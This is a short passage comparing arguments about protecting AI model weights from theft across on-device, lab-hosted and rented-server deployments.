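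These arguments describe different deployments, so they conflict less than they seem to. The first applies to a model shipped to customers on a device, where the thief has the chip, the encrypted file and plenty of time. The second applies to a lab that keeps its best model on its own servers. The hardest case to judge is a rented server, where the developer depends on another company to guard the building and enforce the limits.
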